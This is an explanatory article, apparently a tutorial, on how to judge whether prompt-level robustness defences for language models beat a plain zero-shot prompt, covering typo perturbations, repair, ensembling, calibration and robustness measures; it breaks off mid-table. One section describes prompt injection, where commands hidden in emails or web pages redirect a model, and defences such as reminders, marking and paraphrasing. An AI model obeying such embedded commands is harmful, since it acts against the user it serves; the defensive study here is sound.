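# Robust Prompting Methods against Plain Zero-Shot Prompting: How to Tell Whether a Defence Beats the Baseline

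## What is compared, and what a win is supposed to show

A large language model is a program that continues a text. The text it receives is called the prompt. To ask the model a question, a user puts the question in the prompt, usually with an instruction on how to answer it. The answer can change when the prompt changes in ways a human reader would hardly notice, such as a mistyped word, an irrelevant sentence or a different order of the answer options. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines robustness for language models as the ability to respond accurately and relevantly despite such changes.

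Recent models remain sensitive to small changes to a prompt's text. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging of the word-level changes (typos, split or merged words, extra spaces) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced one letter in every tenth word with its neighbour on the keyboard. This lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%.

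Researchers have proposed many prompting methods to reduce such losses. A prompt-level defence changes the prompt, or the way a program calls the model and combines its outputs, but not the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). The usual baseline is a plain zero-shot prompt, which consists of the task instruction and the question, with no worked examples or protective text. A higher score than the baseline on altered questions is not enough to show that a defence has made the model more robust, though its inventors commonly draw that conclusion.

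### Plain, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

Here is one invented question, with the answer 3, in the four forms that recur in this literature.

| Prompt | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | Solve the problem. A crate holds 24 apples. Half are green, and a quarter of the green ones are bruised. How many green apples are bruised? |
| Few-shot | Solve the problem. A box holds 10 pens. Half are red. How many red pens are there? The answer is 5. A crate holds 24 apples. Half are green, and a quarter of the green ones are bruised. How many green apples are bruised? |
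| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Solve the problem. A crate holds 24 apples. Half are green, and a quarter of the green ones are bruised. How many green apples are bruised? Let's think step by step. |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Solve the problem. A box holds 10 pens. Half are red. How many red pens are there? Half of 10 is 5, so 5 pens are red. The answer is 5. A crate holds 24 apples. Half are green, and a quarter of the green ones are bruised. How many green apples are bruised? |

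A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples. A chain-of-thought prompt has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, either by asking for it or by showing examples with written-out reasoning. These methods can have a very large effect on accuracy even on ordinary, undamaged questions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared plain, few-shot and both kinds of chain-of-thought prompt on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, using an OpenAI model of the time. The plain prompt solved 10.4% of the problems, and eight solved examples raised that to 15.6%. The sentence "Let's think step by step", with no examples, raised it to 40.7%, and eight examples with written-out reasoning raised it to 48.7%. These gains have nothing to do with robustness, but a prompt that far ahead on clean questions could lose a good deal of accuracy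 to typos and still score highest.

Many newer models can reason at length before answering without being asked to, so a plain prompt already gets part of what a chain-of-thought prompt once added. But more reasoning does not necessarily give more protection. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off and on, clean accuracy barely differed (90.8% and 90.5%), but accuracy with keyboard errors was lower with reasoning on (75.8%) than off (81.5%). Researchers comparing prompts therefore have to state the model's settings as well as the prompt.

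A plain zero-shot baseline also has to specify the prompt's wording. Benchmarks turn each item into a prompt with a template, a fixed text with slots for the item's contents. Many templates can express the same task, and a score from a single template is one point in the range of scores they produce. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, collected 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. They reported the median score over each dataset's templates and the range of the middle half of the scores. They did not pick the best template by its score on the evaluation data, because that would leak information from the test into the prompt.

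### What changes in the prompt, and who changes it

A perturbation is a change to the question, the instruction or the layout that should not change the correct answer. In the apple problem, the typo in "A crate hodls 24 apples" perturbs the question, and so does an added sentence about what the crate cost. "Sovle the problem" perturbs the instruction. Extra blank lines perturb the layout, as would reordering the answer options if the problem had any. The software service *perturber* (2026) generates such changes, and can also recast a text in legal or childlike language, state a fact through an equivalent negation, and reorder the premises.

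The claim that a change to a question "should not change the correct answer" needs evidence. Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They had a language model judge samples of every type of change and three human experts check the riskiest ones; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Without such a check, a lower score may only show that the question got harder.

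Perturbations also differ in origin. Some are accidents, such as a user's typos, and the natural test is to draw them at random and average the results. A tester can instead search for the changes that do the most damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such a search is useful even when no attacker is expected, because a system that fails once in a billion cases will almost certainly pass a million random trials, whereas a search may find the failure.

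Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, measured how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. Their search finds the words in a question that most influence the model's output, tries a batch of plausible typos in them, keeps the version that brings the model closest to refusing to answer, and repeats the process for each further typo. Four random typos lowered the average accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 50.1% to 47.5% over three benchmarks. Four typos from the search lowered it to 38.2%, a drop more than four times as large. "Robust to typos" is therefore ambiguous unless we know how the typos were chosen. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats resistance to the worst permitted attack and stability under small changes as two separate properties.

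An attacker who knows the defence is harder to stop, because they can study how it works and revise the hostile text until it gets through. This is called an adaptive attack, whereas a static attack stays as it was before the defence existed. Carlini and colleagues, writing mainly about image classifiers, argue that evaluators should assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, and they consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. The attacker may also want something other than a wrong answer, such as making the model obey a command hidden in a document. The relevant measure is then the attack success rate, which is the share of hostile inputs that achieve the attacker's aim.

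### PromptRobust as an early model

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *PromptRobust*, a benchmark by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023). They crossed zero-shot and few-shot prompts with task-oriented instructions, which describe the job, and role-oriented instructions, which cast the model as, for example, a mathematics instructor. They attacked the best three prompts of each type on 13 datasets, from sentiment analysis to mathematics, and produced 4,788 altered prompts. Their measure was the performance drop rate, the fraction of the clean score lost under perturbation.

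| Level | Change to the instruction | Example | Average drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos within words | "answer" becomes "answex" | 17% and 21% (two attacks) |
| Word | Synonyms or words that fit the context | "answer" becomes "address" | 31% and 33% (two attacks) |
| Sentence | Irrelevant text at the end | "and false is not true" | 11% and 12% (two attacks) |
| Meaning | Instructions composed in another language, then translated into English | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

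The word-level figures are the highest (the paper's introduction gives an even higher figure, 39%), but they need careful interpretation. Some altered prompts no longer mean the same as the originals, such as an instruction to calculate the "address" of a mathematics problem. Five evaluators found at least 85% of the altered prompts acceptable, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that leaving out the unacceptable ones did not change their conclusions. They also describe the perturbations as simulations of plausible user errors, although their attacks search for changes that cause the model to make mistakes, using about 100 passes over the data for one prompt. The drop rates are therefore closer to a bad case than to the effect of ordinary user errors.

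PromptRobust perturbs only the instruction and leaves the sample (the individual question or text to classify) intact. One instruction often serves thousands of samples, so a flaw in it can spoil every answer, while a flaw in a sample spoils only one. Some requests, such as one for a story about a fox, also have no separate sample. This argument holds for an operator who writes instructions, but it does not cover the more common arrangement in which a developer checks the instruction once and the public types the questions. The two targets can give very different results. When Gan and colleagues aimed one of the same character-level attacks at the instruction, Mistral-7B lost an average of 0.1 points over the two benchmarks that had an instruction to attack.

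The choice of target also affects the benchmark's comparison of few-shot and zero-shot prompts. The average drop rate was 21% for few-shot prompts and 33% to 34% for zero-shot prompts, but the attacks altered the instruction and left the solved examples clean. Three clean examples state the task a second time, so they may well help a model when the instruction is garbled but not when the question is. Zhu, Wang and colleagues did not test chain-of-thought prompts.

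### The four accuracies

Comparing a plain prompt with a defended one involves four accuracies, because each prompt has a clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on the original items, and a perturbed accuracy, the share on their altered versions. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for RoP, a defence in which a model first repairs the question and then answers it under an automatically generated instruction. The figures below are averages over six arithmetic benchmarks with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

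| | Clean items | Items with character errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot prompt | 84.3% | 77.5% |
| Defended prompt (RoP) | missing | 82.2% |

The win is the difference within the right-hand column, 4.7 points. That column alone does not show whether a defence reduces the loss caused by perturbation. Suppose a plain prompt falls from 70% to 60% under perturbation, one defence scores 70% on both clean and perturbed items, and another falls from 80% to 70%. Both defences beat the plain prompt by 10 points on perturbed items, but only the first removes the loss. The second loses the same 10 points as the plain prompt and scores higher because it is better at the task.

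Mu and colleagues measure every method's loss from the plain prompt's clean accuracy, which gives RoP a loss of only 2.1 points. This measure can make misspellings appear to improve accuracy. In their results on MultiArith, one of the six benchmarks, a chain-of-thought prompt scored 96.3% on misspelled questions, while the plain prompt scored 90.5% on clean ones. The chain-of-thought prompt probably scores well above 90.5% on clean questions too.

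Some conclusions are still possible without RoP's clean accuracy. If it were 89.0%, which is quite believable, RoP would lose as many points to character errors as the plain prompt does. But when an irrelevant statement was inserted, accuracy fell to 58.9% with the plain prompt and 74.0% with RoP. RoP's clean accuracy would have to be 99.4% for those losses to match, so RoP very likely gives some real protection against irrelevant statements.

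### From a higher score to added robustness

The inference that a defended prompt adds robustness because it scored higher on perturbed items depends on five premises. If any one fails, the higher score may still be correct and useful, but it no longer supports the conclusion.

1. The measure captures robustness. Apart from the missing clean scores, an average can conceal movement underneath it. If ten right answers turn wrong and ten wrong ones turn right, accuracy stays where it was, and *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports flips of this kind when irrelevant context enters the prompt.

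2. The two arms, meaning the two sides of the comparison, differ only in the defence. RoP also gives the model solved examples and a second call. On AQUA, a benchmark of multiple-choice mathematics problems, it used about 1,493 tokens (word fragments) per misspelled question, including the cost of generating its instructions, and the plain prompt used 628. A matched budget, with equal calls or tokens for both arms, would show whether the extra computation alone buys the gain.

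3. The scorer treats both arms alike. A program usually has to pick the final answer out of the model's text, and its success can depend on the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tried two phrases for eliciting the final answer on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With one phrase the chain-of-thought prompt won by 54.8% to 12.7%; with the other, the plain prompt won by 54.3% to 52.3%.

4. The difference exceeds chance. RoP's lead on misspelled AQUA questions, 63.0% against 57.9%, amounts to 13 questions out of 254. Whether that is much depends on how many questions each prompt alone got right, which a paired comparison counts question by question and two averages do not reveal.

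5. The tested perturbations and models resemble those that the defence will meet. Mu and colleagues generated a separate repair instruction for each type of perturbation; the one for irrelevant statements tells the model to remove extraneous details. Users do not announce which mistake they are about to make. The model matters too: on misspelled AQUA questions RoP gained 5.1 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only 1.3 on average with GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini.

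## How the prompting methods work

RoP repairs a damaged question before the model answers it. Other prompt-level defences combine the answers to several versions of a prompt, change the solved examples in a prompt, or adjust the model's probabilities for the possible answers. All of them need something that a plain zero-shot prompt does not, such as extra model calls, solved examples or advance knowledge of the perturbation. These requirements limit where a developer can use a defence, and they often mean that the defended prompt has more resources than the baseline.

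### Repairing the text before answering

RoP has two stages, error correction and guidance, and a language model writes the instructions for both. To prepare the first stage, Mu and colleagues take questions from a training set and have GPT-4o alter them. Depending on the perturbation, it scrambles or changes letters ("times" becomes "tmies"), inserts look-alike characters, swaps neighbouring words, replaces words with others that sound the same ("be" becomes "bee"), or adds plausible but irrelevant statements. The researchers then pair each altered question with its original.

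The next step uses Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier method for generating instructions. GPT-4o receives several pairs, with the damaged question labelled as the input and the original as the output, and has to write an instruction that would turn the input into the output. For scrambled letters, it wrote an instruction to correct the spelling and improve readability while preserving the meaning and the answer options. The same procedure produces the guidance instruction, with corrected training questions as the inputs and their answers as the outputs.

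When a new question arrives, RoP makes two calls:

1. The model receives the correction instruction, the example pairs and the damaged question, and rewrites the question.
2. The model receives the guidance instruction, some corrected questions with their answers, and the rewritten question, and answers it.

The guidance instructions are ordinary. The one for misspelled AQUA questions is to solve the problem and choose the correct option, which a plain prompt could also include. The solved examples are therefore probably most of what the second stage adds.

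Mu and colleagues give two reasons for separating the stages. First, a single prompt for both repair and reasoning makes the model pursue two different objectives. When they tried such a prompt, it scored below the plain prompt in four of six tests. Second, they argue that solved examples help more when they resemble the question, and RoP applies the same correction to the examples and the question.

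RoP needs training questions with known answers and two model calls per question. It also requires knowing the perturbation in advance, because the wrong correction instruction could be useless or harmful. For example, an instruction to fix spelling leaves an irrelevant sentence in place, and an instruction to remove extraneous details might delete a necessary number from a clean question.

RoP may also need a second, stronger model. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the answers in the main tests. It is less clear which model rewrote the questions. Mu and colleagues name GPT-4o as an example of a model that could do this, but their formulas use the same symbol for the model that corrects and the model that answers. If GPT-4o did the rewriting, part of the defended prompt's score is due to the stronger model. They also tested a version that used GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of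 GPT-4o.

A repair step can also work without a language model. Mu and colleagues compared RoP with an ordinary spell-checker, which replaces a misspelled word with the most common dictionary word within two edits of it. This needs no extra model call, but the program checks each word on its own, so it would accept "bee" in place of "be" because "bee" is also a word. It may also wrongly change a technical term into another word.

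*Self-denoising* applies the same idea to the instruction. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, give the model a damaged instruction and ask it to return the undamaged version. The request also lists words that the model must not change, such as the answer labels, and includes three examples of damaged and repaired instructions. In one, "given pair of sentences" has become "made coupling of condemns", apparently because an automatic synonym search used the legal meaning of "sentences". The tests used two kinds of damage, replaced words and character errors. All three examples show replaced words, so this method also relied on some advance knowledge of the tests.

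Since many questions share one instruction, this takes much less work than repairing every question, but it doesn't fix typos in the question itself.

In the iterative form, the model keeps repairing its own output until the instruction stops changing or five rounds have passed. Agrawal and colleagues have the model always choose the most probable next token, so another round on an unchanged instruction would produce the same text. But a stable instruction can still be wrong. One of their attacks changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion". The model might repair this to "Estimate the emotion", which is fluent and would probably stay the same in further rounds, but describes a slightly different task.

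Agrawal and colleagues also tested a repair method that does not ask the answering model to fix anything. *Perplexity smoothing* relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Typos and odd word choices tend to raise it. The method works as follows:

1. It ranks the words of the instruction by how much the perplexity changes when each one is deleted.
2. It masks the highest-ranked word, and a second model proposes five replacements.
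3. It keeps the five versions of the instruction with the lowest perplexity and moves on to the next word, up to a total of ten.

The method needs two additional models, though both can be small (GPT-2 and DistilRoBERTa in these tests). No step checks that the meaning stays the same. A correct but unusual word can raise perplexity as much as an error does, and the method may replace it with a more predictable word that is wrong.

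### Voting over several versions

Template ensembling means prompting a model with the same question in several formats and combining its answers. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) created the formats by varying details such as the capitalisation of "QUESTION", the punctuation after it, the line breaks, and the numbering of the answer options. Each ensemble had five formats, so each question took five model calls.

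The standard version averages the probability of each answer over the formats and chooses the answer with the highest average:

chosen answer = the *y* with the largest (1/*N*) × [*p*(*y* | *x*, *f*₁) + … + *p*(*y* | *x*, *f*ₙ)]

Here *x* is the question, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the *N* formats, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *f*) is the probability the model assigns to answer *y* when the question appears in format *f*.

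Averaging works well if each format causes small errors in different directions. It works badly if one format produces a very confident wrong answer. Suppose that a model has to classify a favourable film review, and that it gives these invented probabilities:

| | Positive (correct) | Negative | Answer from this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Positive |
| Format 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Positive |
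| Format 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Negative |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.57 | Negative |

The first two formats give the right answer, but the third pulls the average below one half. A majority vote counts only each format's answer, so "positive" wins by two to one. Seleznyov and colleagues inspected the members of their ensembles and found that a single poor format sometimes distorted the average in this way.

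Majority voting also has the advantage of needing only the model's answers. Some commercial services do not reveal probabilities, so users cannot average them. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore used voting for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.

Voting ignores how confident the model was, so it can be wrong where averaging is right. If the correct label is "positive" and the three formats give it probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, the average is 0.62 and the prediction is correct, while voting predicts "negative". Neither method helps if most of the formats are bad.

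*Instruction ensembling* varies the wording of the instruction rather than its layout. Agrawal and colleagues give the model the same request and examples as in self-denoising, but have it choose its words partly at random to produce five different repairs of the damaged instruction. The model then answers every question under all five, and they take the majority answer. Their tasks had two possible answers, so an odd number of versions ruled out ties. The method adds five calls at the start and four more for every question, whereas self-denoising adds at most five for a whole dataset.

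An ensemble can only average out features that differ between its members. If the question contains a misspelled word, all five prompts contain the same misspelling, even though their formats or instructions differ. To protect against errors in the question, an ensemble has to vary the question itself.

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called SelfDenoise. It makes many copies of the input text and hides a random selection of words in each, so an altered word can do no damage in the copies that hide it. The model fills in the gaps and classifies each completed copy, and the most common answer becomes the final one. The self-denoising of Agrawal and colleagues is a different method, with no masks and no vote.

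This makes it possible to certify some answers. A certificate is a proof that no replacement of up to a given share of the words can change the answer. In the simplest version of the proof, the winning answer must have a probability of more than 0.5 + Δ, where Δ is the probability that at least one altered word stays visible in a random copy.

For example, suppose an attacker may replace one word in a 20-word text. If each copy hides 18 of the 20 words, the altered word is visible in 10% of the copies. In the worst case, all of these switch to another answer, so the original answer is safe if more than 60% of the copies give it. If each copy hides only 10 words, the altered word is visible in half of the copies. More than 100% of the copies would then have to give the original answer, so it can never be certified with this version of the proof.

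A strong guarantee therefore requires hiding most of the text, which makes the task harder for the model. Filling in the gaps is meant to help, but a model can reconstruct only so much from a few words. When at least 70% of the words are hidden, Zhang and colleagues delete the masks instead. For the larger perturbations in their tests, the best settings hid 80% or 90% of the words, so those certificates did not depend on the model filling in gaps.

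Zhang and colleagues used 500 copies to certify each answer, which takes up to 1,000 calls if the model also fills in the gaps. The certificates cover replaced words but not added sentences, which change the length of the text. They apply only to the whole procedure, not to the same model with a plain prompt. When Zhang and colleagues tested SelfDenoise against real attack programs, they hid only 5% of the words because this worked better. The proofs and the attack tests therefore concern quite different versions of the method.

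### Changing the examples or adding a warning

A few-shot prompt normally contains clean examples, even if users' questions are full of errors. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, put errors in the example questions too. To give an invented example, the prompt might contain "A box holds 10 pnes. Half are red. How many red pens are there?", followed by normal reasoning and the answer 5. This shows that a question with a typo still has an ordinary answer. They used eight examples and put errors in none, one, two, four or all of them.

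They tried four kinds of change to the question: adding typos, substituting synonyms, repeating a sentence, and giving an intermediate result. In the apple problem, the intermediate result could be "12 apples are green". Giving it makes the question easier in principle, but the unexpected number may lead a model to a wrong answer.

This method matches the examples to the damaged question, whereas RoP repairs the question and pairs it with corrected examples. It saves a model call, since it only makes the prompt longer at test time. But someone has to supply solved examples and know what sort of damage to put in them. Zheng and Saparov suggest using it when the user knows the sort of damage in advance, for instance with mathematics problems copied from online forums, which may contain typos and leftover web code.

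Shi and colleagues (2023) used an even simpler method, adding a one-sentence instruction to ignore irrelevant information in the question. This requires no extra model calls or examples. Unlike RoP's correction stage, it leaves the irrelevant text in the prompt, so the model has to disregard that text while solving the problem. But it also avoids a separate rewriting step, which could delete a necessary fact. The instruction is aimed at irrelevant information, so there is no obvious reason it should help with typos.

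Chain-of-Defensive-Thought (2025) addresses prompts that contain reference documents, some of which may be false or hostile. It gives the model solved examples that work out which references are relevant and reliable before answering the question. For instance, if one of three documents disagreed with the other two about the year a bridge opened, the example would compare them before settling on a year. The method requires suitable examples, a longer answer and some basis for doubt, such as a contradiction between the documents or a conflict with what the model learned in training. If the only document gives a plausible but false date, the model has no such basis for doubt.

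Several of these methods rely on written reasoning, and there is also a theoretical argument that longer reasoning is itself protective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, describe reasoning as a repeated calculation. At each step, the model computes a new internal state (a list of numbers) from its previous state and the question. They show that if a perturbation changes the question by an amount ‖δ‖, then after *K* steps the output changes by at most

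[*A*γᴷ + (*C* / (1 − γ)) × (1 − γᴷ)] × ‖δ‖

The number γ is an upper bound on how strongly a change in the previous state affects the next one, and *C* is the same bound for a change in the question. *A* is the largest effect the perturbation can have on the first step, per unit of ‖δ‖. Wang and colleagues assume γ is below 1, so that effects on the state fade over time. They conclude that more reasoning steps reduce the influence of a perturbation but can never remove it.

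The formula probably supports neither half of this conclusion. As *K* grows, the factor in square brackets moves from *A* towards *C* / (1 − γ), so it shrinks only if *A* is the larger of the two. But the first step starts from the same state with and without the perturbation, so *A* cannot be larger than *C*, and *C* is smaller than *C* / (1 − γ). If *A* and *C* are both 1 and γ is 0.5, the factor is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two, and close to 2 after many. The upper limit gets looser with more reasoning because the damaged question enters the calculation again at every step. An upper limit also cannot prove that some effect must remain, since the true effect may lie anywhere below it.

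Experiments therefore have to settle the question. Wang and colleagues report that their tests on four open models agree with their theory, but GPT-5.4 had larger losses when its reasoning mode was on, which suggests the opposite.

### Adjusting the output scores

Some defences change how a program chooses the answer without changing the prompt. When a question has a fixed set of possible answers, the program can read the model's probability for each and take the highest. The prompt's format, label words or examples may skew these probabilities, for instance by raising the probability of "positive" for every review, good or bad.

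Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, correct for such a constant bias. Their method collects the probabilities for a batch of questions, averages the logarithm of each answer's probability over the batch, and subtracts this average from the value for each question:

adjusted score of *y* for question *i* = log *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) − (1/*B*) × [log *p*(*y* | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*y* | *x*_B)]

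*B* is the number of questions in the batch, and the prediction is the answer with the highest adjusted score. In an invented batch of four film reviews, with a prompt that favours "positive", the average log-probability is −0.30 for "positive" and −1.51 for "negative" (natural logarithms).

| Review | Probability of positive | Probability of negative | Adjusted score, positive | Adjusted score, negative | New answer |
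|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.79 | Positive |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.10 | Positive |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.30 | Negative |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.21 | 0.59 | Negative |

Without the adjustment, the program would label all four reviews "positive". The adjustment raises the probability a review needs to count as positive to about 0.77, so the last two become "negative". It does not change the order of the reviews from most to least positive.

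If two of the reviews really were positive and two negative, the adjustment is an improvement. But if all four were positive, the probabilities could be exactly the same, and the adjustment would introduce two errors. The method cannot distinguish a prompt that favours "positive" from a batch of mostly positive reviews. As Seleznyov and colleagues point out, it implicitly assumes that the possible answers are about equally common.

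Batch Calibration needs the model's probabilities and a batch of questions, but no correct answers or extra model calls. Zhou and colleagues describe the additional computation as negligible. The method works only for classification and multiple-choice tasks where every question has the same set of answers. It also corrects only for effects shared by the whole batch. A bad prompt format affects every question, so the method can compensate for it, but a typo in one question hardly changes the averages.

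*Sensitivity-aware decoding* does look at individual questions. It comes from Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, who found that a model's sensitivity to changes in the input can serve as a rough indicator of its accuracy, even when the correct answers are unknown. Their method therefore penalises answers whose scores fluctuate when the input changes slightly:

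chosen answer = the *y* with the largest α × *P*(*y* | *x*) − (1 − α) × *s*

*P*(*y* | *x*) is the usual probability of answer *y*. The penalty *s* is the variance of the model's raw output scores (the numbers it converts into probabilities) over several altered copies of the input. The weight α determines how much the penalty counts.

Suppose α is 0.7, "positive" has a probability of 0.55 and a variance of 0.30, and "negative" has a probability of 0.45 and a variance of 0.02. "Positive" then scores 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.295, and "negative" scores 0.7 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.309. The method chooses "negative" because its lower variance outweighs its lower probability.

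The published formula doesn't show which answer *s* belongs to, but the penalty has to differ between answers, because subtracting the same number from all of them would never change the winner. This is also a reason to use the raw scores rather than probabilities. In a task with two answers, the probabilities add up to 1, so they always have the same variance and would get the same penalty.

Sensitivity-aware decoding needs access to the model's output scores and several extra calls for each question. The result also depends on how one alters the input. Seleznyov and colleagues used a simplified version that replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary. Such changes can easily destroy the meaning of a question, and an answer that changes when the question no longer makes sense is not necessarily unreliable. Their results for this method may therefore be weak evidence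 about versions with gentler alterations.

### Defences against hostile text

Applications often put outside text, such as an email or a web page, into the same prompt as the user's request. The model receives everything as one continuous text, so a command hidden in the email may look just like a command from the user. Defences try to keep the user's instructions distinct from the outside text.

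A reminder restates the rules, for example that the model should summarise the email and not follow any commands in it. Developers often place it after the outside text, so that the attacker's words are not the last ones in the prompt. The only overhead is a few extra tokens.

Marking makes untrusted text recognisable to the model. The application puts special markers around the text or changes its appearance throughout, and uses the prompt to instruct the model not to follow any instructions in marked text. The application has to know which parts came from outside. This is easy with a retrieved web page, but impossible if the attacker is the user and the hostile text is the request itself.

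Paraphrasing has a model reword the input before the main call. Some attacks depend on an exact string of characters that a search program found, and rewording tends to break that string. A command in plain English is more likely to survive, because a good paraphrase keeps its meaning. This defence needs an extra call for each input, and the paraphrasing model also has to process the hostile text, so it may follow the hidden command.

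## Measuring a gain in robustness

A defence can achieve either a higher score on perturbed questions or a smaller loss without achieving the other. Different measures can therefore favour different defences, so anyone claiming that one prompt is more robust than another has to name the measure.

In the formulas below, *C* is clean accuracy and *P* is perturbed accuracy. The accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₙ come from *n* prompts with the same meaning, and *ā* is their average.

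| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed accuracy | *P* | How often is the model right on altered questions? |
| Absolute drop | *C* − *P* | How many points does the perturbation cost? |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − *P*/*C* | What fraction of the clean accuracy does it remove? |
| Spread | highest *a* − lowest *a* | How much can the choice of prompt matter? |
| Standard deviation over prompts | √{(1/*n*) × [(*a*₁ − *ā*)² + … + (*a*ₙ − *ā*)²]} | How far from the average is a typical prompt? |
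| Worst-prompt accuracy | lowest *a*, or the lowest result for each question, averaged over questions | How bad can the result be with an unlucky prompt? |
| Answer consistency | share of prompt pairs that give the same answer to a question, averaged over questions | How often does rewording leave the answer unchanged? |

### Clean and perturbed accuracy

Suppose that a plain prompt and two defences get these results:

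| | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| Defence A | 88% | 78% | 10 points | 11.4% |
| Defence B | 72% | 70% | 2 points | 2.8% |

Defence A raises accuracy by eight points on both clean and perturbed questions. Accuracy still drops by 10 points when questions are perturbed, so A made the model better at the task but not more robust. Defence B has a far lower drop rate than the plain prompt, but only because the model does worse on clean questions, while getting no more perturbed questions right.

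The *difference of differences* separates the two effects. It takes the defence's lead over the plain prompt on perturbed items and subtracts its lead on clean items. With the subscript 1 for the defended prompt and 0 for the plain one:

*D* = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

Rearranging the terms gives (*C*₀ − *P*₀) − (*C*₁ − *P*₁), which is the plain prompt's drop minus the defended prompt's drop. For Defence A, *D* = (78 − 70) − (88 − 80) = 0. For Defence B, *D* = (70 − 70) − (72 − 80) = 8.

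B's 8 points come entirely from its losses on clean questions, so *D* means little without the perturbed accuracy. A third defence that scored 80% on clean questions and 76% on perturbed ones would have a *D* of only 6, but it would get six more perturbed questions right in every hundred and lose nothing on clean ones.

If a share *q* of users' questions contain the perturbation, the defence's overall lead over the plain prompt is (*C*₁ − *C*₀) + *q* × *D*. Defence A leads by 8 points whatever *q* is. Defence B's lead is −8 + 8*q* points, so it does worse than the plain prompt unless every question contains the perturbation, in which case the two are equal. A developer should clearly prefer A, even though A adds no robustness.

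Researchers in image recognition faced the same problem earlier. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers and found that higher accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images often just reflected higher accuracy on standard ones. They fitted a line to the results of 78 ordinary models to predict accuracy on the unfamiliar images from accuracy on the standard ones. *Effective robustness* is the amount by which a model beats this prediction. *Relative robustness* is how much an intervention raises a model's accuracy on the unfamiliar images, which corresponds to *P*₁ − *P*₀ here.

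Taori and colleagues argue that a useful intervention needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, and they found real cases with only one. On a set of video frames, models trained to withstand adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ones built on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. These ResNet-50 models resembled Defence B but did worse, because they also lost accuracy on the difficult images.

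The comparison with a fitted line also exposes an assumption in *D*, namely that a perturbation costs every prompt the same number of points. It might instead remove the same fraction of right answers, or reduce the odds of a right answer by the same factor. For the plain prompt, the odds fall from 80:20 to 70:30. Each assumption predicts a different perturbed accuracy for a prompt without any special protection:

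| Assumed effect of the perturbation | Prediction for A (88% clean) | Prediction for B (72% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss in points | 78% | 62% |
| Same fraction of right answers lost | 77% | 63% |
| Same reduction in the odds | 81% | 60% |
| Actual result | 78% | 70% |

Defence B beats the prediction by 7 to 10 points in every case. Defence A matches it, beats it by one point or falls three points short, so a small positive or negative *D* is weak evidence either way. Results from several plain prompts with different clean accuracies would help to show which assumption fits, because a single prompt supplies only one point on the line.

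Accuracy and stability may be linked in language models too. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that prompts with higher average performance also perform more consistently when their style changes. If this holds generally, a defence may make the model's results steadier just by making it better at the task.

Calculating the drop rate requires the defended prompt's own clean accuracy, which is missing for RoP. Agrawal and colleagues calculate the drop rate properly, applying each defence to both the clean and the damaged instruction. They also report that the defences hardly change clean accuracy, so a lower drop rate in their tests means more right answers under perturbation. But a drop rate can also be low because the model's clean accuracy was already poor. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% with or without typos, so its drop rate is about zero.

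### Variation between prompts

Often, none of the different wordings or layouts of a prompt is a "clean" version to start from. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, therefore test a model with several equivalent formats, report the spread, and define a *performance interval* from the lowest accuracy to the highest.

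The interval is more informative than the spread alone, as these invented accuracies for five formats show:

| | Accuracies | Average | Spread | Standard deviation |
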